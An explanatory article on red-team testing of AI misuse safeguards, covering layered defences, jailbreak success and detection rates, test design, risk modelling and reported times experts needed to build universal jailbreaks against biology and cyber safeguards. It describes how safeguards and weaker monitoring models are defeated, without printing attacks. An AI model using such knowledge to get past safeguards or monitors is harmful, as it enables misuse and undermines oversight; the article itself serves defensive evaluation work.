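# Red-team testing of AI safeguards and the comparison of its results over time

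## What is a red-team test of an AI safeguard, and what can it report?

AI developers put safeguards around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with a weapon or a cyberattack, or to detect attempts to get it. In a red-team test, people or programs act as attackers and try to defeat a safeguard. They usually use a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

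Developers now base release decisions partly on these tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. How far that judgement can be trusted depends on who attacked the safeguards and how hard they tried.

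### One harmful request, layer by layer

An attacker usually has to get past several safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with the defences they expect leading companies to use. Suppose a person with no scientific training wants this developer's AI assistant to help with a biological weapon.

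The person must first open an account, which requires passing an identity check like those banks run on new customers. The check is meant to make it hard for a banned user to return under another name, and it does little to stop a first request.

Next, an input classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks the request. If the classifier rates the request as harmful, it rejects the request and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the model, which has undergone refusal training, meaning the developer has trained it to follow written principles that forbid this kind of help. If the model answers anyway, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together and can still block the answer.

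The developer keeps the log after the conversation ends. Users who repeatedly make suspicious requests get a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The developer also pays a bounty for jailbreaks that outsiders report, and buys others on black markets if a novice could conceivably afford them. It adds these jailbreaks to the training data of the model and the classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours, so an attack that works one day may fail two days later.

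*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep the person out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as bounties and patching, are meant to keep the others effective as new attacks appear.

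OpenAI safeguards Astra in much the same way, with trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection that looks for abuse outside the live exchange. The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Only a small group of testers gets the advanced cyber capabilities at first.

A test need not cover every layer at once. Clymer and colleagues would leave bans out of the main test, since testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer would instead tell testers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their score. A separate team would set the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity check. Leaving out a layer without testing it separately is riskier because, as the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) pointed out, a red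 team cannot find all the flaws in a system's defences if it cannot test all the components.

### From war games to chatbots

The name "red team" goes back to a Prussian war game. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recounts that American planners kept the colours in the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union, and that the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams to simulate attacks on classified systems and find weaknesses that needed repair.

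*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI, including for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that make a trained model fail. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term "red-teaming". Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The US government ordered companies to share the results of their red-team safety tests, but later withdrew the order. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), which recounts that episode, also concedes that what counts as AI red-teaming remains unclear.

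Some supporters of red-teaming think its scope has become too narrow in AI. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams once challenged the assumptions behind a whole plan, but in AI they mostly look for flaws in a single model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, so that testers also examine the ordinary software around the model. A safeguard test is narrow by either standard, but testers can score a narrow target.

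### Penetration tests, benchmarks and capability tests

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. In one of its definitions of *penetration testing*, assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent a system's security features. In another, they mimic real attacks, so the two kinds of test overlap. The main difference is that a penetration tester starts from the system and looks for ways in, while a red team starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. In Clymer and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A red team using that model would care little about a flaw that only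 a state intelligence service could exploit, but a penetration tester would still care about it.

In this field, a benchmark is a fixed attack set, written in advance and run unchanged on every system. It is easy to repeat. Real attackers see what fails and try something else, and a red team can do the same with adaptive attacks, which it develops or adjusts against the particular safeguard under test. Developers often want both fixed and adaptive attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, alongside new rounds of automated red-teaming.

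A capability test, by contrast, measures whether the model could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. Capability testers therefore do best with a version of the model that has none, because otherwise a refusal may be mistaken for ignorance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that capability tests alone can support the case for deploying a model that lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once the model has that ability, the developer must show that its safeguards hold, and red-team tests are used to check this.

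### Three kinds of result

Red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings, such as a description of a weakness and how to reach it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces numbers. A test can report that a weakness exists, how often attacks succeed, or how much effort a success takes. A single test can report all three. Suppose a tester sends 300 inputs over 38 hours and gets nothing useful, then finds a reusable wording, applies it once to each of ten target requests, and gets full answers to nine.

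If a test finds wording that gets past a safeguard, the developer learns that the safeguard has a hole to repair. That result is nearly useless as a measure of the safeguard's strength, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested by December 2025.

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. If the judge gives each goal a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, the rate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of goals, here 9/10, or 90%. Counting inputs instead of goals gives 9/310, or 2.9%, which is also a correct description of the same 310 inputs.

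Neither number measures how the safeguard would perform against other attacks. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a success rate on its own describes one set of attacks on one configuration of the system, scored by one judge. Any wider claim treats the rate as an estimate of the probability of success across a whole population of attacks. To specify that population, the testers must define what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers would make and how often, and what resources and information the attackers have.

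Effort is how much work an attacker needs to succeed, which here was 38 hours of one person's time. Clymer and colleagues would plot it as a curve for each tester, with hours spent on one axis and requests fulfilled on the other. This tester's curve is flat for 38 hours and then rises to nine requests. The flat stretch is more informative than the 90% figure for a developer who wants to know whether a novice would give up before succeeding.

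Published results can be harder to classify. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack drew answers to all eight target queries in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This finding is about whether such an attack exists, and the threshold is strict: the statement would still be true if an attack had gotten full answers to seven of the queries. The hours indicate how much effort went into the search, but they don't measure the effort a successful attack requires, because no attack met the threshold.

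### Detection is not the opposite of success

Classifiers and account monitors need their own scores, because a safeguard that flagged everything would catch every attack but be unusable. If 100 of 10,000 requests to a classifier were attacks, flagging everything would catch all 100 but also wrongly flag the other 9,900.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
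| Attack | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless request | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 (correct passes) | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the safeguard flags or blocks. It equals hits divided by hits plus misses, which here is 90/100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard flags or blocks. It equals false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes, which here is 99/9,900, or 1%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common attacks are, but the reviewer's workload does. Of the 189 flags here, 99 are false alarms. If only ten of the 10,000 requests were attacks, the same two rates would produce about eleven false alarms for every hit.

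A stricter setting usually catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused far too many requests, and a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the 2026 system refused 0.05% of production traffic, meaning requests from ordinary users. That figure includes correctly refused attacks, so at most five in every 10,000 of those requests were false alarms.

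A missed attack succeeds only if the model then gives correct harmful help. Suppose that, of the ten misses in the table, the model refuses four and answers three incorrectly. Only the other three attacks succeed, so the success rate is 3% even though 10% of attacks go undetected. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or within a novice's reach. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

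In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, but in live use a classifier might have blocked some of those requests, and some of the answers might have been useless.

An attack can also be detected and succeed anyway, as when offline monitoring flags a conversation an hour after the user received the answer. The flag may still lead to a ban, but a ban protects only against the user's later requests.

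### Why a changed result is hard to read

New jailbreaks keep appearing, so the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly. Each reassessment is a new round, meaning one complete test with its own testers, attacks, budget and date. Suppose the attack success rate is 40% in a spring round and 10% in an autumn round. The developer may have improved the safeguard, or the spring testers may have been experts and the autumn testers beginners. The autumn team may also have used only the spring attacks, which the developer had since patched.

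The scoring may also have changed, which can alter the reported success rate even when the safeguard and the attacks stay the same. For the 100 attacks in the table, a judge who counts every attack that got past the classifier reports a success rate of 10%. A judge who counts only the attacks that drew an answer reports 6%, and one who requires a correct answer reports 3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix that mismatch, just as running more attacks in the autumn would not show whether the fall from 40% to 10% came from the safeguard, the testers, the attacks or the scoring.

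## How is a test designed, step by step?

A developer first states the claim it wants to check, then describes the attacker, specifies the system under test, recruits testers and gives them a budget. It also defines success, appoints a judge and decides when the testers stop. Someone must keep records during the test, and afterwards the developer fixes the weaknesses the testers found and tests again. Changing almost any of these choices can change the result, even if the safeguard stays the same.

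### Five principles and a template

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* set out a five-step plan for developers. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, from red-team tests, fixed attack sets or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer collected. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why. The institute would like outside reviewers to see this justification and the public to see a version of it, redacted if necessary.

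The institute also released a template of concrete questions that developers can answer as they work through the steps. If two developers answer the same questions, a reviewer can more easily see where their tests differed. The principles are general enough to suit any threat model, so each developer still has to choose its own budget, thresholds and stopping rule.

### The claim and the attacker

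Usage policies consist mostly of prohibitions, such as a rule against using the model for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute recommends turning each prohibition into a requirement on the safeguards, in this case that they prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. Taken literally, that requirement is violated if anyone succeeds even once, so a developer who wants a claim that could pass a test must also specify the type of attacker and the amount of effort. For example, a tester who gets the model to answer nine out of ten prohibited questions after 38 hours refutes the claim that nobody can defeat the safeguard, but not the claim that novices can't defeat it in 20 hours.

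*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* includes a bank of questions for organisers, who should also decide early whether the test is meant to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a broad range of them or assess the risk from one. Testers searching broadly should move on once they have found a weakness, while testers assessing one weakness should keep using it to see how much harmful help it yields. Even on the same system, testers searching broadly will therefore tend to report more weaknesses but fewer harmful answers than testers assessing one.

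A vague threat model can skew which risks testers examine. In the six exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped broad aims would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Testers can therefore record many successes and still leave the harder areas unexamined.

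### The system and the testers

Next, the developer records what the testers will attack, including the model version, the classifier settings and any safeguards it has switched off. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, as Edwards reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Harmful answers from these versions are not evidence that the released safeguards fail.

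Even on a faithful copy of the live system, a test can make the safeguards look weaker than they are against a novice. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that patches its safeguards every 24 hours, and they assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day. A tester with a universal jailbreak has no such limit and could work through every test request before the next patch. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

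Some attacks work only on the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes the core of red teaming as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond benchmarking the model alone.

The testers should have at least as much access and information as real attackers will have. Clymer and colleagues let testers reword or split up requests, attempt them in any order, and use the internet, other AI models and black markets. A real novice needs the answers in a particular order, so letting testers work in any order makes their job easier and the result more conservative.

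Whether testers know the correct answers also affects the result. In the most realistic arrangement that Clymer and colleagues consider, testers don't know the answers and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission, much as a novice would lose time by acting on bad information. Their main proposal replaces the penalty with a limit of one submission every five minutes. A third option is to give testers the correct answers in advance, so they can see where the model went wrong and question it further on that point. This makes the safeguard look weakest, but it removes any advantage returning testers would have from already knowing the answers.

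The test's designers also have to decide how to pay the red team. An employee with shares in the developer has a reason not to find a flaw that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues propose giving contractors a flat wage and a bonus for successful attacks, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. Participants in a public bounty would earn money only for requests they fulfil.

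### Budget, success and the judge

A budget limits each tester's hours, inputs and money. In the exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed, subject-matter experts had more freedom than the time-limited crowdsourced testers and explored other risks in greater detail. With a 20-hour limit, the test would have recorded a complete failure for the tester who succeeded after 38 hours. A limit on inputs favours different attackers than a time limit does, because it stops a program that tries thousands of variations but hardly affects a person who spends an hour thinking about each one.

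Testers define a successful attack with two thresholds, the score an answer needs to pass and the number of requests that must get a passing answer. Suppose an attack is tried on ten requests, and the answers score 0.9 out of 1 on six of them and 0.6 on the other four. If success requires eight passing answers, the attack succeeds with a pass mark of 0.5 and fails with a pass mark of 0.8. A developer who sets the pass mark after reading the answers can therefore decide whether the attack counts as a success.

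The count also depends on which requests are in the set. Clymer and colleagues want threat-model experts to write the requests and withhold them from the team building the safeguards, which might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Some real requests are too dangerous to show to testers. The developer can substitute safer ones but must then show that they are fair substitutes, for instance by training the model to refuse them as thoroughly as the dangerous ones.

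The judge should work from a written marking scheme and, ideally, not know who made the attack. Judges make mistakes, and a lenient one can report useless answers as jailbreaks. Organisers must also decide whether testers see their scores. Clymer and colleagues would show testers the score for every submission, which helps them improve a partial success. A real novice often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so hiding the scores is more realistic and will probably lead to fewer successes.

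### Stopping, logging and repair

Without a stopping rule, the organisers can end the test when they like the result. If a team has found nothing after 200 hours, stopping there gives the developer a clean result, even though the team might have found a way through in another 100 hours. A critic with an unlimited budget could likewise keep testing until something broke. If everyone stops at the first success, the test measures how long that success took, but the developer learns little about how many other people could have done it. The smaller the chance of failure the developer wants to rule out, the longer the test must run without a success to be convincing.

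The log should record each input, answer, classifier score, grade and time, along with the version of the system. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends logging testers' activities as one way to reduce the risks of a security test. In a safeguard test, a full log also lets a second judge regrade the answers with a different pass mark and a later team rerun the attacks. Neither is possible if the organisers keep only the final success rate. One early Anthropic exercise led to a public dataset of 38,961 attacks that others could use on their own models.

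The developer should find out why the attack worked before repairing anything. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to look for root causes, which may lie in procedures as well as technology. If engineers had installed an old version of the classifier by mistake, training the new version on the successful attack would not correct that mistake.

Rerunning the old attack after a repair shows whether the developer has blocked that attack, but reveals little about whether a slightly different one would work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each newly found jailbreak and giving each variation to a different tester, so that even a rare jailbreak provides enough material to test the patching. They also bar the developer from training on the testers' attacks except through its normal patching, since the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping only these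 particular testers.

### A test plan for a biology classifier

Suppose a developer has built input and output classifiers to block dangerous biology requests and wants to know whether a novice could get past them. The numbers in this plan are invented.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 40 hours, a novice cannot get useful answers to eight or more of ten dangerous biology requests. |
| Attacker | One person with no biology training, less than $30,000 and ordinary internet access. |
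| System | The release version of the assistant, with refusal training and both classifiers at their live settings. No patches during the round. No actual bans, but each would-be ban costs the tester two hours. |
| False alarms | The classifiers may flag at most 50 of 5,000 harmless biology questions (1%). The developer checks this first and then locks the settings. |
| Requests | Ten low-risk substitutes from biosecurity experts, hidden from the safeguard team. |
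| Testers | Twelve outside contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and no shares in the developer. They know how the classifiers fit together but not the correct answers. Each earns a flat wage and a bonus for success. |
| Budget | Per tester: 40 hours including penalties, 2,000 inputs, and $2,500 for tools and jailbreaks. In total: at most 480 hours and 24,000 inputs. |
| Success | An answer passes with a score of at least 0.8, where 1 matches the same model without safeguards. A tester succeeds with passing answers to eight requests, by any mix of attacks. |
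| Judge | Two biologists grade each answer separately, without knowing the tester. A third settles disagreements. Testers see their scores. |
| Stopping rule | Each tester stops at eight passing answers, 40 hours or 2,000 inputs, whichever comes first. The others carry on. Nobody may extend the round. The test director halts it if an answer contains truly hazardous information. |
| Verdict | One successful tester refutes the claim. |
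| Log | Every input, answer, classifier score, grade, time and penalty, in encrypted storage. |
| Repair and retest | Repairs within 30 days. The developer then reruns each successful attack with five variations, and holds a new round with six old testers, six new ones and ten unseen requests. |

The $2,500 figure is based on the assumption that a novice would need most of the $30,000 for equipment and materials. Leaving out patches makes the test harsher than live use, but it means all twelve testers attack the same system.

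Suppose eleven testers fail, and the twelfth gets an eighth passing answer after 33 hours of work, during which they would have been banned twice. The penalties add four hours, bringing the total to 37 hours, so the claim fails.

Other reasonable plans could have changed the verdict. With a 30-hour budget, the tester would have run out of time. With a penalty of four hours per ban, the clock would have reached 40 hours before the eighth answer. With a pass mark of 0.85, an answer that scored 0.82 would not have counted, and the tester would have had three hours left to replace it. If the developer had required nine answers, the result would be unknown, because the tester stopped at eight.

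### From effort to an estimate of risk

Even when the result is clear, the developer still has to decide whether 37 hours is long enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one way to decide, using the example by Clymer and colleagues. The institute wrote this example with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

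The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm of one kind above a threshold. Three other claims support it. The first is that the only serious danger is the assistant helping novices along one known route to harm. The second is that expected harm along that route stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its policies for testing and repair. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

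Red-team results support the second of these. The developer takes each tester's effort curve, adds the penalties for bans, combines the curves and extends the trend to longer attacks. This gives E(r), the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get answers to r requests. E(r) is a random quantity because some attackers will be quicker than others.

The model then estimates how the delay affects the chance of success. Let u(t) be the probability that a novice succeeds after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards, and s(t) the same probability with safeguards. If a novice without obstacles makes Q useful requests per unit of time, r requests take r/Q. The two curves are related by

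s(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q).

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but arrives later by the time lost to the safeguards. To get from this to expected harm, the developer needs a, the number of attempts in a year, D, the damage from a successful attempt, and f(t), the distribution of how long novices keep trying. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ s(t) f(t) dt.

The same calculation with the success curve for a world without the assistant gives the existing risk. The difference between the two is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds. (The published formula for the existing risk contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently a misprint, since the text defines the baseline as no assistant at all.)

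Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, half giving up after 10 weeks and half after 25. Suppose also that each week of useful work with the assistant costs another week and a half of evading safeguards. Ten weeks then contain only four weeks of useful work, and 25 weeks contain ten. With invented success probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 25 weeks | Expected successes per year |
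|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 12% | 1.70 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.60 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 1.59 to 0.49 successes a year. The developer multiplies the remaining uplift by D and compares the result with its threshold.

The shape of E(r) matters as well as its size. If novices instead spend six weeks finding a universal jailbreak and no more time on jailbreaking after that, the ten-week novice still gets four weeks of useful work, but the 25-week novice now gets 19. If 19 weeks of work give a 10% chance of success, expected successes rise to 1.1 a year and the uplift rises to 0.99, about double its previous value. A red-team test that covered only the first ten weeks could miss this difference.

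Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. It also assumes that attempts are independent, though one published jailbreak could help every novice at once. Finally, it assumes that novices who meet a safeguard keep making the same requests in the same order and only lose time, but they might instead find a route to harm that needs fewer forbidden answers.

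The red-team evidence depends on the assumption that the testers are at least as good as the novices. If they are worse, E(r) is too long and the estimated risk is too low. The test requests must also represent what novices would ask, and the main evidence for that is expert judgement. Experts also supply many of the model's numbers and the argument that its assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution at every step could burden companies with false warnings.

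The argument also depends on how quickly the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that always improves its safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time. Risk rises this slowly because the novices in their example need weeks or months to do harm. If an attack takes only a few days, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

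I find the six assumptions less troubling than this dependence on slow attackers.

### Older guidance and unfinished standards

Computer security has had written guidance on testing for much longer. In NIST's 2008 guide, SP 800-115, Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to adopt a testing policy, follow a repeatable and documented method, set objectives for each test and fix the weaknesses they find. The four stages of their method for penetration tests are planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers who gain partial access go back to the discovery stage and use what they have learned. Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-115*, a summary of the guide, calls planning the most important stage because mistakes there affect every later one.

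Much of this also applies to safeguard tests, including written permission, rules about what testers may attack, and secure handling of the data. Data handling may matter even more here, since the log can contain the answers that the safeguards should block. Scoring is less similar, because a penetration tester who opens a forbidden file has plainly succeeded, whereas a chatbot's answer may be partly right or too vague to use. The developer of an AI safeguard therefore has to add pass marks, judges and rules for counting attempts.

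International standards for AI red-teaming were still in preparation in late 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover the planning, execution, documentation and reporting of red-team tests on all types of AI system. The project began in April 2025, and the German standards institute, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. A working group has drafted Part 8, on systems that generate text, but it is also still under development. Part 2 (2025), which is finished, applies general software-testing standards to AI.

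In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reached a second public draft in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST's more recent work on evaluation mostly concerns benchmarks. A draft from early 2026 advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, as Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (2026). The draft also cautions that automated benchmarks suit stable, verifiable tasks better than tasks that change or involve people, as most red-team tests do. For now, the UK institute's principles are the more direct guide to testing misuse safeguards, though they are voluntary and the institute expects to revise them.

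### Reassurance without rigour

In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every concern about AI safety verged on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. A US executive order at the time mentioned red-teaming eight times but didn't specify who should take part, what resources they should have or how they should report the results. Organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises the paper reviewed. They usually disclosed their spending on crowdsourced testers but not on experts. The paper still considered red-teaming useful inside companies, but objected to public claims that outsiders couldn't check.

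Some developers have since published more details, including the hours their testers spent and the threshold for success. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues still considered red-teaming only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security require.

Writing down the criteria in advance keeps a developer from changing them to suit the results, provided that someone outside the company holds a dated copy of the plan. The developer of the biology classifier, for example, couldn't shorten the budget to 30 hours after seeing a success at 37. But the plan itself can make the test too easy for the safeguard to pass. A developer could commit in advance to giving five beginners two hours each, count only ten perfect answers out of ten as a success, and honestly report that nobody succeeded. A private plan also doesn't stop a company from publishing only the rounds it passed.

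Independent testers have less reason to go easy on the safeguard, and some know things the developer does not. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that state-backed evaluators can bring in national security expertise. Outsiders still depend on the developer for access, and a contractor who hopes for more work may hesitate to embarrass a client. What they can find also depends on what they are allowed to do. A reviewer who only reads the developer's evidence can find a lenient judge or a missing log, but will not discover an attack that none of the testers tried.

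## How is the effort needed to break a safeguard measured?

Testers usually manage to break both weak and strong systems. Once they have, they can't tell the two apart by success rate, because a good universal jailbreak gets answers to most requests on either one. The systems can still differ in how much work it took to find the jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute developed universal jailbreaks that drew answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, but it still considers strong defences worthwhile because they give governments time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so a dangerous capability will probably become available without safeguards at some point. Until then, good defences on the leading systems delay easy misuse, though a safeguard that an attacker can break in ten minutes adds nothing to that delay.

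Most of the published comparisons measure effort in hours of an expert's time, and one recent leaderboard uses dollars.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison covers two unnamed leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers to biological misuse requests. On the second, achieving the same goal took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time required. Both attacks got the systems to comply at similarly high rates, so a weaker result on the first system doesn't explain the shorter time. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one.

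Xander Davies, whose team at the institute runs these tests, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk to other researchers, and said the team was working on better ones. He also gave approximate times for two other comparisons.

| What differs | Harder to break | Easier to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | About 42 |
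| Domain, on the same model | Biological misuse: 5 hours | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | 30 |
| Provider, among recent models | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |

The effort needed to break a safeguard differs almost as much between domains on one model as it does between the two release dates. A team that tested biology one year and another domain the next could therefore report a large change even if the safeguards had stayed the same.

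Domains differ this much because developers aim their extra defences at a few of them. A classifier trained to catch biological misuse does not stop fraud. Requests that resemble biological misuse are also less often harmless than those in many other categories, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. But the institute found that coverage was uneven even within single categories, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

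Differences between providers seem to come mainly from how much each one has invested in defences. There is only weak evidence that smarter models recognise and refuse attacks without special help, as some researchers once expected them to. When the institute compared models' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a difficult science benchmark, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

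The effort also depends on whether the model's weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training cheaply and run it without classifiers. The written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *Security Stress Test*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that an older public bypass worked unchanged on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer of a closed system could block that bypass for all users, but DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

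### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. According to OpenAI, an attack that took experts six hours to develop got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query the company had supplied. The attack also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. Rerunning old attacks doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT when The Decoder's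 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the result.

A later result, for GPT-5.6, is less detailed. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some of which took only hours to develop.

The difference between seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 does not show that progress has stalled, because the first figure is for biology and the second is for cyber. The cyber attack worked on all the queries OpenAI supplied, while the institute says only that the biology attack achieved a high rate of compliance. The testers had probably improved too. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so an hour of expert work in 2026 may achieve more than an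 hour in 2025.

Six hours could be a large improvement over GPT-5.5's predecessors. On the model Davies described, requests outside biology took only ten minutes, and earlier OpenAI models may have been equally weak on cyber. But the institute has not published a comparable cyber time for any of them.

### Unfinished searches and the hazard of success

Even when two tests match in every other respect, a single time from each is weak evidence for comparing them. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can be used to estimate how weak that evidence is. In a safeguard test, the "survival time" is the time until a tester's first success.

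Suppose five testers attack the same safeguard, with a limit of 20 hours each. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 17 hours. Of the other two, one leaves for another job after 12 hours and one reaches the limit. The three successful testers took 10 hours on average, but reporting that figure would ignore the two who didn't succeed. Counting those two as successes at 12 and 20 hours would also be wrong, because we know only that they would have needed longer. Statisticians call such times *censored*.

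The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, recalculates the share of unsuccessful testers at each success, using only the people still searching at that moment:

- At 4 hours, one of five succeeds, which leaves 80%.
- At 9 hours, one of the remaining four succeeds, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 17 hours, only two are still searching and one succeeds, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The tester who left at 12 hours is counted in the first two steps but not after that. This gives an unbiased estimate only if the reason for leaving had nothing to do with the search. If testers tend to quit when they are making no progress, the estimate understates the effort needed to break the safeguard.

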